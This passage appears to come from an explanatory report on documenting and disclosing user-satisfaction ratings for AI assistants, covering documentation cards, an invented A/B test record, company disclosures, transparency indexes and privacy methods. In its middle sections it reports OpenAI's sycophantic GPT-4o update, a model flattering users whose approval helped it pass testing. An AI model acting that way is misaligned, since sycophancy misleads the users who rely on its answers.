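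A reader can understand the study from this SPHERE card in under a minute but couldn't repeat the survey, because the card doesn't include the wording of the questions or the labels on the scale.

EvalCards, from Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), summarise a model's test results in one place, with columns for the ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and the way the model was prompted. The form has no dedicated place for human ratings, so a satisfaction survey would have to go in the footnotes. The cards could still help readers notice missing information. When the researchers filled in cards for three published models, they had to write "N.A." in many boxes, including every box on outside risk assessments.

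There is little evidence that any of the three has changed what researchers publish. Loakman and Lin completed a HEDS sheet for their ReproHum study, but one would most expect to find such a sheet in a project about repeating experiments. Mei and colleagues write that forms like these have been adopted but have not solved the problem. The EvalCards paper leaves it to later studies to establish how useful its cards are.

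Ma and colleagues tried SPHERE on four people. Two had written papers covered by the review, and making a card led both to consider testing their systems over a longer period. The other two were PhD students. Each used a paper to plan a repeat of its study, then revised the plan after seeing the study's card. The revised plans were more accurate. One student had at first overlooked two of the study's three parts. However, the students might have improved their plans on a second attempt even without the card, and the trial had no student who revised a plan without one for comparison.

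The main objection to all these forms is that they take time. Mei and colleagues accept that a team testing new versions of a model every few days may reasonably put speed first. Ma and colleagues cite interviews with machine-learning practitioners who saw a similar form for datasets as a distraction from more important work. Some of them wrote as little as they could. A longer form could make this worse, because bored researchers may fill it in carelessly.

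But leaving the details out doesn't save time overall, because each reader then has to look for them. It took Howcroft and colleagues up to half an hour per paper to search for details that the authors could have written down in minutes, and often the details weren't there. Authors may also have to answer questions years later, as Atanasova and colleagues did.

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) picks out 20 questions from HEDS and points out that researchers can complete most of the sheet before they collect any data. Writing down the exclusions and analysis first also keeps a team from choosing them later to get the result it wanted.

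### A record for one satisfaction question

A single survey question needs much less documentation than a full datasheet. The invented record below describes an A/B test comparing the tax assistant Nadia used (version A) with the one that first asks about private use (version B).

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out which version leaves users more satisfied |
| Construct | How content people are with the help they got in one conversation, when it ends. Not whether the advice was right |
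| Exact wording | "How satisfied are you with the help you got in this conversation?" |
| Scale labels | 1 = very dissatisfied, 2 = dissatisfied, 3 = neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, 4 = satisfied, 5 = very satisfied. No answer selected in advance |
| Timing | Once per person, when they close the chat. The question appears alone on a company form, not in the assistant's own words |
| Who was asked | All 20,000 account holders who asked about a tax form between 2 and 15 March 2026. A random half had each version, and nobody knew there were two |
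| Planned size | At least 475 answers per version, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points if the standard deviation is 1.1 |
| Response rate | A: 820 of 10,000 (8.2%). B: 780 of 10,000 (7.8%). No follow-up of people who didn't answer |
| Exclusions | Answers from employees' accounts, under a rule set before the test: 20 for A and 30 for B. This left 800 and 750 |
| Number of answers, from 1 to 5 | A: 40, 64, 136, 320, 240. B: 45, 75, 150, 285, 195 |
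| Analysis | Difference between the two averages, as planned. A: 3.82. B: 3.68. Difference: 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Check of the advice | None |

A paper might reduce all this to "Users were significantly more satisfied with version A." That is accurate for the people who answered. The record also shows that about 92% of people didn't answer, that the difference is only about a seventh of a point, and that nobody checked whether the version people preferred had given them the right figure. Readers can also use the number of answers at each point on the scale to calculate that 70% of A's raters and 64% of B's picked 4 or 5.

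## What companies publish about their own satisfaction measures

A company writing about its own product mostly decides what to reveal, whereas reviewers can ask a researcher for missing details. Yet the company may have millions of ratings and use them to choose which model everyone gets.

### Four accounts of human ratings

OpenAI once published a good deal about its raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes how about 40 contractors helped to train and test InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper includes the contractors' instructions, which told them to put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and readers need the instructions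 to know what "preferred" meant.

OpenAI's 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is much less specific about ratings. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices between two answers, and usage patterns as evidence from its A/B tests, but gives no values for any of them and no threshold that a new version has to reach. It describes the people in the test only as a small number of users.

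Without those figures, nobody outside the company can judge how strong the evidence for releasing the update was. Suppose the positivity rate rose from 80% to 82%. With 2,000 ratings for each version, that rise could easily be due to chance, but with 200,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be.

OpenAI admitted that it had communicated badly. It didn't announce the update in advance because it had expected it to be subtle, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. It promised to explain the known limitations of future updates, but it didn't promise to publish the test results behind them.

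Meta's paper on training with heart reactions is more informative. Han and colleagues report the share of replies that got a heart, the size of the A/B test, confidence intervals and the weight hearts had in training. The first figure matters most, because it shows that the 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms.

They report a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's scores and changes in heart reactions, but they removed the numbers from the chart behind it. Readers can't tell how large the changes were, or how big a difference in score would predict a noticeable difference in hearts. The correlation is also based on only ten versions of the assistant, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99.

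Han and colleagues give even less detail about whether people keep using the product. A user's odds of still being active in the second week were 5% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that got a thumbs-up, and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down. They mark these results as statistically significant but don't give the number of users or the share who stayed.

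In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues list the positivity rate for each month from October 2024 to November 2025 and the number of rated interactions behind it, so readers can work out the margin of error. For a full month, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points if the ratings are independent. The rate fell from 83.5% in August 2025 to 81.2% in September, then returned to 83.7% in October. A dip that size is very unlikely to be sampling error. Readers can't tell from these figures what caused it, but they can ask Anthropic about that specific drop.

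The monthly numbers don't show how many people rated Claude. Every full month has between 42,855 and 42,859 interactions, which is about 600,000 divided by 14. The researchers evidently drew equal samples from each full month, so a month in which ratings doubled would have about as many interactions in the sample as any other.

This table compares the four accounts:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-4o update (2025) | Meta's hearts (2025) | Claude's thumbs (2026) |
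|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raters were asked or could do | Instructions published | Click thumbs or choose between answers; wording not stated | Add a heart to a reply | Click thumbs up or down |
| Raters | About 40 contractors | "Small number" of users | Users of Meta AI | Users who chose to rate |
| Response rate | Doesn't apply | Not stated | About 0.1% of replies | Not stated |
| Sample | About 33,000 prompts for the reward model | Not stated | At least 1 million prompts per version; number of users not stated | 563,612 rated interactions; total ratings not stated |
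| Result | Preferred to GPT-3 about 85% of the time | Favourable; values not stated | Hearts up 9.7% and 28% | 72.8% to 83.7% positive, by month |
| Uncertainty | Margin of 3 points | Not stated | 95% intervals | 95% intervals for the main comparisons |
| Used in training | Yes | Yes; weight not stated | Yes, with weights | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that the account leaves the detail out, though the company may have published it elsewhere. For example, the study only warns of bad incentives "if such feedback is used to train preference models", but Anthropic's help pages tell users that it may train on their thumbs ratings. No entry in the table is marked "not found", a stronger claim that would require searching everything the company has published.

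Even a thorough search can miss relevant material. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched for public information about six companies that hadn't submitted any themselves, and had an AI agent do the same search. On an average of 13 of 100 questions per company, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed. On an average of 8, the people found material that the agent had missed. The agent was most useful for questions about how people use a model after its release, where the information tends to be scattered over many pages. User ratings are that kind of information, so one failed search is weak evidence that a company has published nothing about them.

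### What the transparency index asks

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they publish 100 pieces of information about their main model and how they build and run it. One of the 100 is about user feedback. To earn that point, a company has to tell users how to submit feedback and publish a summary of what they submit.

*OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that helps run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, contains OpenAI's own submission for its o3 model. In it, OpenAI mentions the thumbs buttons and a public feedback form, and confirms that it doesn't publish "an aggregated or categorized summary of that feedback". The form already asks people to say whether an answer was inaccurate, not useful or harmful, among other options, so OpenAI could produce a rough summary by counting the responses in each category.

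IBM met all seven of the index's criteria for monitoring a model after release, so it earned the point. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none, so they must have missed it.

The requirement is easy to meet. The index's example of an acceptable answer is a statement that users mainly complain about slow responses, needless refusals and outdated information, with a link to more detail. A company could pass without publishing a positivity rate, a response rate or the wording of any survey question. None of the other 99 criteria requires these either, so readers couldn't infer how satisfied users are even from a perfect score.

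Some of the other criteria do cover the paid raters whose judgements go into training. In its submission for o3, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" on the instructions it gives people who create data, their pay and where they live. Three years earlier, it had published its instructions for InstructGPT, so it is able to describe them, although that was for a research paper and o3 is a product with many rivals.

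The submission also contains a claim based on human judgement. OpenAI had announced that external experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in that of its predecessor, o1, on difficult real-world tasks. The submitted claim doesn't give the number of experts or tasks, or what counted as a major error. The index gave it no credit as an assessment of the model's benefits, on the grounds that such assessments should use real-world tasks and not benchmarks. That objection fits the two test scores OpenAI also submitted better than it fits this claim, and the missing details would have been a better reason to give the claim no credit.

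Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same and many of the new ones are stricter. There is clearer evidence that companies were less willing to take part, as 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

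A second review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), is a little more encouraging. It examined 13 organisations and rated their progress on sharing user feedback as "moderate", both for the leaders and for the rest. The rating covers progress since 2025, so the starting point may have been low. The review also found that companies put more effort into collecting feedback about security risks than about broader safety concerns. Someone who finds a way to break into a system may therefore have a better route for reporting it than someone like Nadia, who was given wrong tax advice.

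### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's 2025 template for this summary, developers state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with the model. This is the closest the Act or the template comes to a rule about ratings, and a company can answer without describing how it collects them. The Act's more technical documentation goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, not to the public. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act works similarly.

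California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is mainly about catastrophic risks. It doesn't require a company to publish a satisfaction score or the question users were asked, and neither do the EU's AI Act and code of practice.

In the United States, a company that advertises a factual claim such as "users prefer our assistant" must have a reasonable basis for it before making it. But the company can usually keep that evidence private unless a regulator or a court asks for it.

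Partnership on AI sees a general move towards private disclosure and argues that this can't replace telling the public. For satisfaction ratings, private disclosure would still be an improvement, because a regulator could check whether a favourable A/B test was large enough to be meaningful.

### Why companies say so little

None of these documents gives a company's reason for withholding satisfaction figures. OpenAI confirms in its submission that there is no summary but doesn't say why, and Han and colleagues don't explain why they removed the numbers from their chart. But companies have given reasons for withholding other information.

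Companies may withhold satisfaction data to protect trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* says the company withholds its product roadmap because the information is proprietary and secrecy protects a competitive advantage. It gives the same reason for withholding the numerical precision at which Anthropic runs its models. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic or other companies would say the same about ratings, since a rival could learn from detailed A/B results which changes users like without paying for the experiments.

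Meta's paper discloses how much weight hearts had in training, how that affected users' reactions and what went wrong, which is more useful to a competitor than a monthly positivity rate would be. The figures it omits, such as the share of new users who stay, are a better guide to how the business is doing. Commercial secrecy therefore seems a better explanation for silence about retention than for silence about how a survey was worded.

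Another stated reason for not publishing data is that its relevance is unclear. When asked about the main outside products that use Claude, Anthropic replied that it couldn't share their usage and that the connection to AI safety was unclear. A company could say the same about satisfaction ratings, but the argument would be weak if it used those ratings to help decide what a model learns. The GPT-4o update, for example, was a safety problem partly because users had liked it.

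The remaining explanations are inferences.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the conversations attached to ratings, which may be about an illness or a divorce, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. Sharma and colleagues published monthly rates for hundreds of thousands of interactions without showing anyone's messages, and Partnership on AI concludes that companies running their own services can track how people use them without compromising privacy.

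Companies may also worry that users will game the ratings. If people knew exactly how much a thumbs-up counted in training, an organised group could click to push the model towards its own views. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". This risk is a good reason to keep the current weight given to ratings and the filters against abuse secret, but it has little bearing on whether to publish last quarter's response rate.

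Satisfaction scores also change quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, so a score for one version could be out of date before anyone finished checking it. Anthropic deals with this by dating each figure in its table. Frequent changes are a reason to publish a series of scores, because a single number can't show a dip like the one in September 2025.

A better reason for caution is that readers would compare companies' scores as if they measured the same thing, when an assistant can score worse just because its satisfied users leave ratings less often. A company in that position has an honest reason not to publish its score, but it would do more good by publishing the score and explaining how it collected the ratings.

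Companies may also fear bad publicity and lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish less about risks than about capabilities because capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk could be used against them in court. The same could be true of ratings. A high score for conversations that later turned out to have harmed people would look bad in court, and a falling score would be bad publicity.

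The simplest explanation for how little companies publish is that hardly anyone asks for it. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher on the transparency index than the others, perhaps because business customers want documentation before they sign a contract, while people who use a free chatbot have no contract to negotiate. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the differences between companies to how much each prioritizes transparency, since IBM scored 95 and xAI 14 with no law forcing either result. The work involved also matters, as one company declined to take part because its team was too busy to write a report.

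Lack of demand and fear of embarrassment together seem to explain more of why companies withhold this information than concerns about privacy or gaming do. Those concerns would not stop a company from publishing the wording of its survey.

### What companies could publish

A company could publish most of what readers need without releasing any conversations. For each month and each version of the model, it could publish a record like the one for the tax assistant's satisfaction question. It could also list any changes to the question or buttons since the previous month, and say whether it used the ratings to train the model, to choose between versions, or both.

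A company that wants to keep its number of users secret can publish the response rate and round its other figures. Readers can still interpret a score if they know that 1.5% of conversations got a rating and that there were about 30,000 ratings, even if they don't know whether the product has 10 million users or 12 million.

For A/B tests, the company could also write down in advance how much better a new version has to score and which other results could block its release. It could publish this rule after the release, when competitors would gain less from it. If OpenAI had done this for the GPT-4o update, readers of its account could have seen how demanding a test the update had passed.

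Totals can reveal individuals' ratings when groups are small. Suppose an assistant's dashboard shows that 41 people at a firm have rated it, 30 of them favourably, and a day later it shows 42 ratings, still with 30 favourable. Anyone who knows which colleague rated it that day can tell that the rating was unfavourable. The usual precautions are to leave out small groups, say those with fewer than 100 raters, and to update the figures less often.

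A company can better protect users' privacy by adding a little random noise to each count, a method known as differential privacy. Suppose 24,000 people gave an assistant a thumbs-up in March and 6,000 gave it a thumbs-down, with one rating counted per person. If the company added noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count before publishing it, the positivity rate would typically stay within a tenth of a percentage point of the true 80%. One person's rating changes each count by at most one, much less than the noise typically does, so nobody could reliably work out from the published counts how that person had voted.

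None of this would work for written comments and transcripts, which are often the best evidence of why people were dissatisfied. Removing names isn't enough, because a description of someone's job, town and illness may still identify them. The company could instead publish counts of the main complaints, as the transparency index recommends, and let an outside auditor read a sample under a confidentiality agreement to check that the categories are fair.
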